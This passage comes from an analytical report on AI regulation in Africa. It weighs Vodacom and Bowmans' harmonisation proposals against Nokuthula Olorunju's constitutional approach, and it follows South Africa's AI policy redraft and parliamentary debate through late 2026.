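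At the end of 2026, Kenya is writing its AI policy and South Africa is redrafting its own, so the two countries could also align their rules without a treaty. Their officials could agree on the meaning of "deployer" and "high-risk" before either parliament passes a law, which is much easier than persuading both to amend laws later.

### The risk of weak common rules

Regional blocs usually decide by consensus, so the government that wants the fewest duties can delay the others. If South Africa wanted bias tests for credit models every year and another SADC member wanted none, the compromise might be a test every three years, or a sentence encouraging companies to test. Companies operating across the region would favour the compromise because it would cost them less, and South African borrowers could get less protection than their own parliament would have given them.

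If the common rule is a minimum, South Africa could keep its annual test and borrowers elsewhere would gain one every three years, but the lender would still face different schedules. A fixed standard would give the lender one schedule but require South Africa to test less often. Vodacom and Bowmans ask for both certainty across markets and national flexibility, and the release doesn't indicate which should take priority here.

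Past African agreements provide only limited evidence that countries writing common rules settle on the weakest text. The ECOWAS act and the Malabo Convention both required independent data protection authorities when many members had none. Their weakness was that governments were slow to act on them. If half the members ignore a strict common rule, companies can still choose to operate where they are supervised least.

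Mutual recognition of licences would make this worse. The lender could get its model approved by a regulator with two inspectors and then use the approval everywhere. Europe has had a milder form of this problem with privacy law. Complaints against many of the largest technology companies go first to Ireland because their European headquarters are there, and other authorities complained for years that Irish cases were too slow.

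Under a safer design, countries would recognise each other's test results but not each other's licences, and each country could suspend a system that harms people there. If Tanzanian data showed that the model refused loans to creditworthy women twice as often as to creditworthy men, the Tanzanian regulator could suspend it in Tanzania without waiting for the South African or Kenyan regulators. It could also send them its findings so they could check for the same problem in their own markets.

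## Objections and the response since publication

Nokuthula Olorunju, an attorney and research fellow at the institute Research ICT Africa, makes the fullest case for strict AI rules in South Africa in her University of Cape Town doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence, Bias and the Rule of Law*. She wants the country to stop waiting and pass binding rules based on its constitution. The thesis became public seven weeks before the Vodacom and Bowmans paper, so it is not a reply to that paper.

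### The argument from the constitution

Olorunju compared several ways of regulating AI and concluded that none is perfect. According to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026), she advises countries to start with a framework they can realistically put into practice.

In a newspaper article a month after the paper came out, *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation*, Olorunju (2026) wrote that South Africa's main problem is a lack of "uniformity and coherence" rather than a shortage of law. She says that several public bodies claim authority over the same areas, their mandates conflict, and nobody is sure who authorises what. She expects people to exploit these gaps.

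She argues that voluntary measures can't close the gaps. Ethical principles aren't legally binding, and a company that regulates itself can pick the ones that fit most easily with what it already does. She concludes that the state has a duty to pass enforceable rules. Otherwise, AI systems that learn from South Africa's unequal past may repeat its racial and gender bias in lending and hiring. She also worries about deepfakes, mass surveillance and systems developed without South African data.

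Olorunju bases the rules on the constitution because it is South Africa's supreme law. Courts can strike down a statute that conflicts with the Bill of Rights, and the Bill's ban on unfair discrimination applies to private companies as well as the state. The state may limit a right only through a law that applies generally, and courts will ask whether a less restrictive means would have served the same purpose. That test would settle the ambiguity in the paper's principle of proportionality, at least for public bodies, which would have to justify their own use of AI.

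She proposes a hybrid framework. Parliament would clarify the mandates of existing regulators and create one oversight body with experts from several disciplines, while avoiding duplicate institutions. Developers and deployers would have to show that they comply with human rights standards and answer for a system throughout its life. An annual "tick-box" exercise would not be enough, IT-Online reported. People harmed by AI would have somewhere to complain, and the public could read about AI in all 12 official languages.

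The institutional part of Olorunju's framework is underdeveloped. When an interviewer asked which existing constitutional institutions could help regulate AI, she answered, "Honestly, all of them", which is hard to reconcile with her complaint about overlapping mandates. The Draft Policy had the same weakness. Her framework would need to name one lead institution for each kind of case.

### Are the existing laws enough?

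The columnist Dirk de Vos disagrees with Olorunju. In *Regulating AI* (2026), he argues that South Africa doesn't need new AI laws, but does need the evidence to apply its existing ones when something goes wrong.

Suppose fraud-detection software freezes a Cape Town taxi driver's mobile wallet on a Friday, and he can't buy fuel until Tuesday. He may have a claim under his contract, and POPIA restricts some decisions that software makes alone. But he can't prove much without knowing why the software flagged him. A record of the payments it examined, the score it gave and what the staff did next would probably settle the matter.

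Somebody still has to make the company keep that record. A regulator might be able to do this under an existing statute, but it would still be a new rule, so de Vos and Olorunju disagree less than they seem to. They differ mainly over what should happen before anyone is harmed. Good records might be enough for the frozen wallet, because the driver notices the problem at once. They work less well for hiring software, because few rejected applicants would know to ask for them, so Olorunju's assessments would matter much more there.

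### Where the thesis and the paper disagree

Olorunju agrees with Vodacom and Bowmans on much. All three start from human rights and apply them to every stage of an AI system's life. They want South Africa to learn from foreign rules without copying them, and to be able to change its own rules as the technology changes.

Olorunju told the university's news service that South Africa had gained from watching other countries regulate first, but that waiting too long could lead to "copy-and-paste" adoption of foreign laws, TechCentral reported. A government that puts off AI rules for years and then faces a scandal will want a law quickly, and the quickest way to get one is to copy another country's. Phasing could therefore produce the imported rules that Vodacom and Bowmans want to avoid.

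Olorunju and Ayman Essam of Vodacom differ most clearly over legal force. In the release, Essam promises "safeguards" but doesn't say whether duties in the first phase would be binding or voluntary. If they are voluntary, Olorunju's objection to self-regulation applies in full. If governments would start with a few binding duties and add heavier ones later, she and Essam disagree mostly about pace.

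The second difference is geographical. South Africa's constitution can't be the legal basis for a rule in Egypt or Tanzania, so common African rules would need a shared foundation, such as the African Charter. But the constitution would still limit what South Africa could agree to. If a regional bloc adopted a rule that let lenders discriminate in ways the Bill of Rights forbids, South African courts could refuse to uphold it. Olorunju's approach would thus set a minimum standard that harmonisation couldn't lower in South Africa, though it offers nothing to people in countries with weaker constitutions or courts.

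TechCentral contrasted Olorunju's thesis with the government's redraft, which it described as deliberately light-touch, and noted that Olorunju does not address the department's work. She is a fellow at the same institute as Alison Gillwald, who sits on the panel reviewing the redraft. The panel also has a member from Bowmans, the commercial law firm that co-wrote the paper, so it includes people from both the firm and an institute where a fellow has proposed a serious alternative to the paper's ideas.

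### What Vodacom stands to gain or lose

Vodacom uses AI heavily. On 25 November 2025 it announced a multi-year agreement to move its main data platforms to Google's cloud and use Google's AI models, including Gemini, across the business. According to Google Cloud (2025), Vodacom will use AI to run its networks more efficiently, personalise customer service and detect fraud. It also plans new financial services, business products, and tools that make entertainment and education easier to use. The group was then processing $460 billion of mobile money transactions a year, so even a small change in the rules for financial AI could affect many payments.

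Several of the paper's proposals could save Vodacom money, but some would also cost it money, and a few would do both.

| Proposal | Possible saving for Vodacom | Possible burden on Vodacom |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms and risk classes | The same technical file could serve several markets | Credit scoring could become high-risk in all of them |
| Easier movement of data | Customer data from different countries could sit on one platform | Stricter protection where national law is now weak |
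| Phased duties | Later spending on audits and specialists | Duties that grow along with regulators |
| Human oversight | None | Staff to review refused loans and frozen accounts |
| Transparency | None | Notices and explanations in many languages |
| Duties over a system's whole life | Some of the work could fall to Google | Monitoring until the system is retired |

Vodacom's interest is clearest on the movement of data across borders. It wants to unify its data under the Google agreement, and Google has had data centres in Johannesburg since 2024. Sending Egyptian or Tanzanian records there would still require a licence or permit from the national authority. Vodacom would benefit directly if African governments removed those requirements. However, it was already asking for freer data flows in 2022, three years before the agreement, so the agreement can't be the original reason for its position.

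Human oversight would be the most expensive principle if governments took it seriously. If Vodacom's software froze 10,000 accounts a day across the group and a proper review took ten minutes, the reviews would take nearly 1,700 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time staff. The company could reduce the cost by reviewing only cases where customers object, but it would then need a complaints process that customers know about.

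The effect of a common risk classification on Vodacom could depend largely on how it treats fraud detection. The EU leaves fraud detection out of its high-risk class, while Kenya's bill would have included it as part of finance. If African governments followed the EU, Vodacom would avoid the heaviest duties for one of its main uses of AI, whereas under Kenya's approach it would face them in every market. The release doesn't propose a class for fraud detection, so it is hard to know how much common risk classes would benefit the company.

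In the 2024 article on Vodacom's website, Mosa Thekiso argued that a local AI ecosystem offers better accountability than tracking foreign AI companies. A year later, the group chose Google's models. Buying good technology is not hypocritical, and few African suppliers could have offered the same range. But Thekiso's reasoning now supports a rule that would burden Vodacom. A Tanzanian regulator can inspect and fine Vodacom far more easily than Google, so it should be able to hold Vodacom fully responsible for the models it buys. Vodacom could then use its size to get information and compensation from Google by contract, which an individual customer could never do.

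### Bowmans' interest

Bowmans advises companies that use AI, so the proposals could both reduce and increase its revenue. Common African definitions would reduce it because clients would need fewer separate legal opinions. Broad principles would increase demand for advice because clients would want to know how much human oversight is enough, and a phased system would bring them back at each new step. Almost any new law creates work for lawyers, and none of this suggests that Kate Paterson's advice is insincere.

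Heather Irvine's seat on the panel reviewing the redraft is more serious. The release omits both that and the Google agreement, which Vodacom and Bowmans could have disclosed in two sentences. It would also help if all seven panel members publicly declared their interests, since specialists in a small field often have clients, grants or employers that give them a stake in the outcome.

### Does it matter who wrote the proposals?

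Vodacom and Bowmans could reply that regulators need people who know how AI systems work in practice. An official who has never run a fraud system might require a company to tell every customer exactly why it froze their account. Vodacom could correctly point out that criminals would use those explanations to avoid detection, and a good regulator would want to hear this before writing the rule.

A company could also use this argument to avoid explaining anything. The regulator could accept the point and still require Vodacom to give customers a general reason and show inspectors the full one in confidence. To work out such a compromise, the regulator needs its own specialists or independent advisers, because without them it can't tell a real technical limit from an inconvenience.

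Vodacom and Bowmans are also not asking for self-regulation, since the release leaves oversight to public institutions, so Olorunju's criticism of self-regulation doesn't apply to them directly. This reply is weaker in countries where those institutions hardly exist. Under a phased approach, companies there might have no working institution to supply with expertise before the duties take effect.

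Olorunju's suspicion that organisations choose convenient principles can be tested against the three UNESCO principles missing from the paper's seven. Two of them, public awareness and cooperation among different groups, appear elsewhere in the release. Only sustainability is absent, though Olorunju lists environmental damage among AI's dangers. This is a real omission for a company that runs thousands of mobile sites that use a lot of energy and is moving its data to large data centres. But it is only one principle of ten, and the paper keeps the costly principle of human oversight, so the list doesn't look designed to spare Vodacom.

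The fairest way to judge the proposals is probably to imagine that a consumer group had published them. Common definitions would still help small lenders as well as Vodacom, and customers would still benefit from a right to human review. The open-ended phasing would still deserve criticism for lacking a deadline. Vodacom's and Bowmans' interests are a good reason to check the details, especially the exemptions and dates, but they can't show that a proposal is wrong.

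### Vodacom's work with the African Union

Vodacom also presents its views to officials in person. Essam met Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's infrastructure commissioner, in July 2026, three months before the paper appeared. According to Telecompaper, Vodacom's strategy for 2030 closely matches the African Union's aim of connecting every African to the digital economy.

Large operators routinely hold such meetings as part of their policy work. Mataboge needs companies to build networks, and Vodacom needs governments to grant licences and spectrum. The report of the meeting doesn't mention the paper or show that the African Union supports it. In 2022 the union's development agency put its name to Vodacom's white paper on data, but the 2026 release doesn't list any public body as a partner.

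### Reactions to the paper

The press coverage was brief and followed the release closely. Gibson quoted only Essam and Paterson, though van Rooyen did discuss the paper alongside South Africa's redraft.

No government, regulator or civil society group appears to have responded publicly to the paper by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of anything, because officials seldom reply publicly to a company's policy paper and might respond in a private meeting or a later consultation. South Africa's department had another reason not to reply, since it was still writing its own policy.

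The organisers of the Africa Tech Festival, an annual technology conference in Cape Town, supplied an article to TechCentral on 27 October, *Governing AI in African markets* (2026). In it, the festival's Kadi Diallo discusses what governments need to put their AI strategies into practice. Many African countries have a strategy, and the hard part is turning it into governance that works. That is a fair challenge to any framework of principles, including the one in the Vodacom and Bowmans paper, because another list of principles won't help a ministry that already has one. Press coverage of the paper doesn't report any debate about it at the festival.

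### South Africa after 21 October

The redraft made little visible progress in the weeks after the paper was published. It isn't clear whether the drafting team met the 30 November deadline that van Rooyen had reported, and the public couldn't check because the text was still private.

On 24 November, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that the officials rewriting the policy had told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. MPs had good reason to want an early look at the new version, even though Cabinet normally sees a policy first, because the April draft had passed through Cabinet with invented references. The officials could have described the panel's method for checking sources without revealing any of the policy.

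Whitehead (2026) also reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that the communications committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act at the same meeting. This was the most important development since the paper appeared, although the proposal is a long way from becoming law. South African parliamentary committees can introduce bills themselves, so MPs would not have to wait for the department to write one. An Act could contain the enforceable duties that Olorunju wants and set out the phases that Vodacom and Bowmans recommend, with dates and penalties.

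The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, had shown some sympathy for regulation before then. At a July symposium held by the technology investors Naspers and Prosus, she called governance a strategic advantage for countries that want to lead in AI, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*. The headline's "adaptive" is close to Paterson's "adaptable", and Olorunju wants adaptability too. They could all support the same policy wording and still disagree about who may change the rules, how often, and whether a company must obey them in the meantime.

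Legislators in South Africa and Kenya have differed on whether to wait for a national AI policy before working on a law. South African MPs were discussing an Act while the national policy was unfinished. Ten days later, a Kenyan Senate committee advised shelving an AI bill until the government had a policy. Waiting for a policy makes the law more likely to fit the government's plans and budget. Starting with an Act makes sense if the policy is repeatedly delayed, as South Africa's has been. MPs could begin with a short Act covering complaints and record-keeping, since neither depends on how the government later organises its regulators.

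The delay has also done some damage to South Africa's standing. TechCentral reported in September that the country was missing from a World Bank count of more than 80 countries with published AI strategies. *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026), an opinion piece published on 1 December, was more hopeful, treating the redraft as an opportunity to build rules in from the start instead of adding them later.

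None of these events shows that the paper influenced anyone. The redraft was already moving towards lighter rules in July, three months before the paper was released. The Kenyan committee's worry about burdening a young industry resembles Vodacom's, and Vodacom controls Kenya's largest operator, but many Kenyan startups had the same worry independently. Better evidence would be a passage in the redraft that matches the paper's wording, or a record of what Vodacom submitted to the department. If the department publishes the panel's recommendations and all submissions with the new draft, anyone can compare them.
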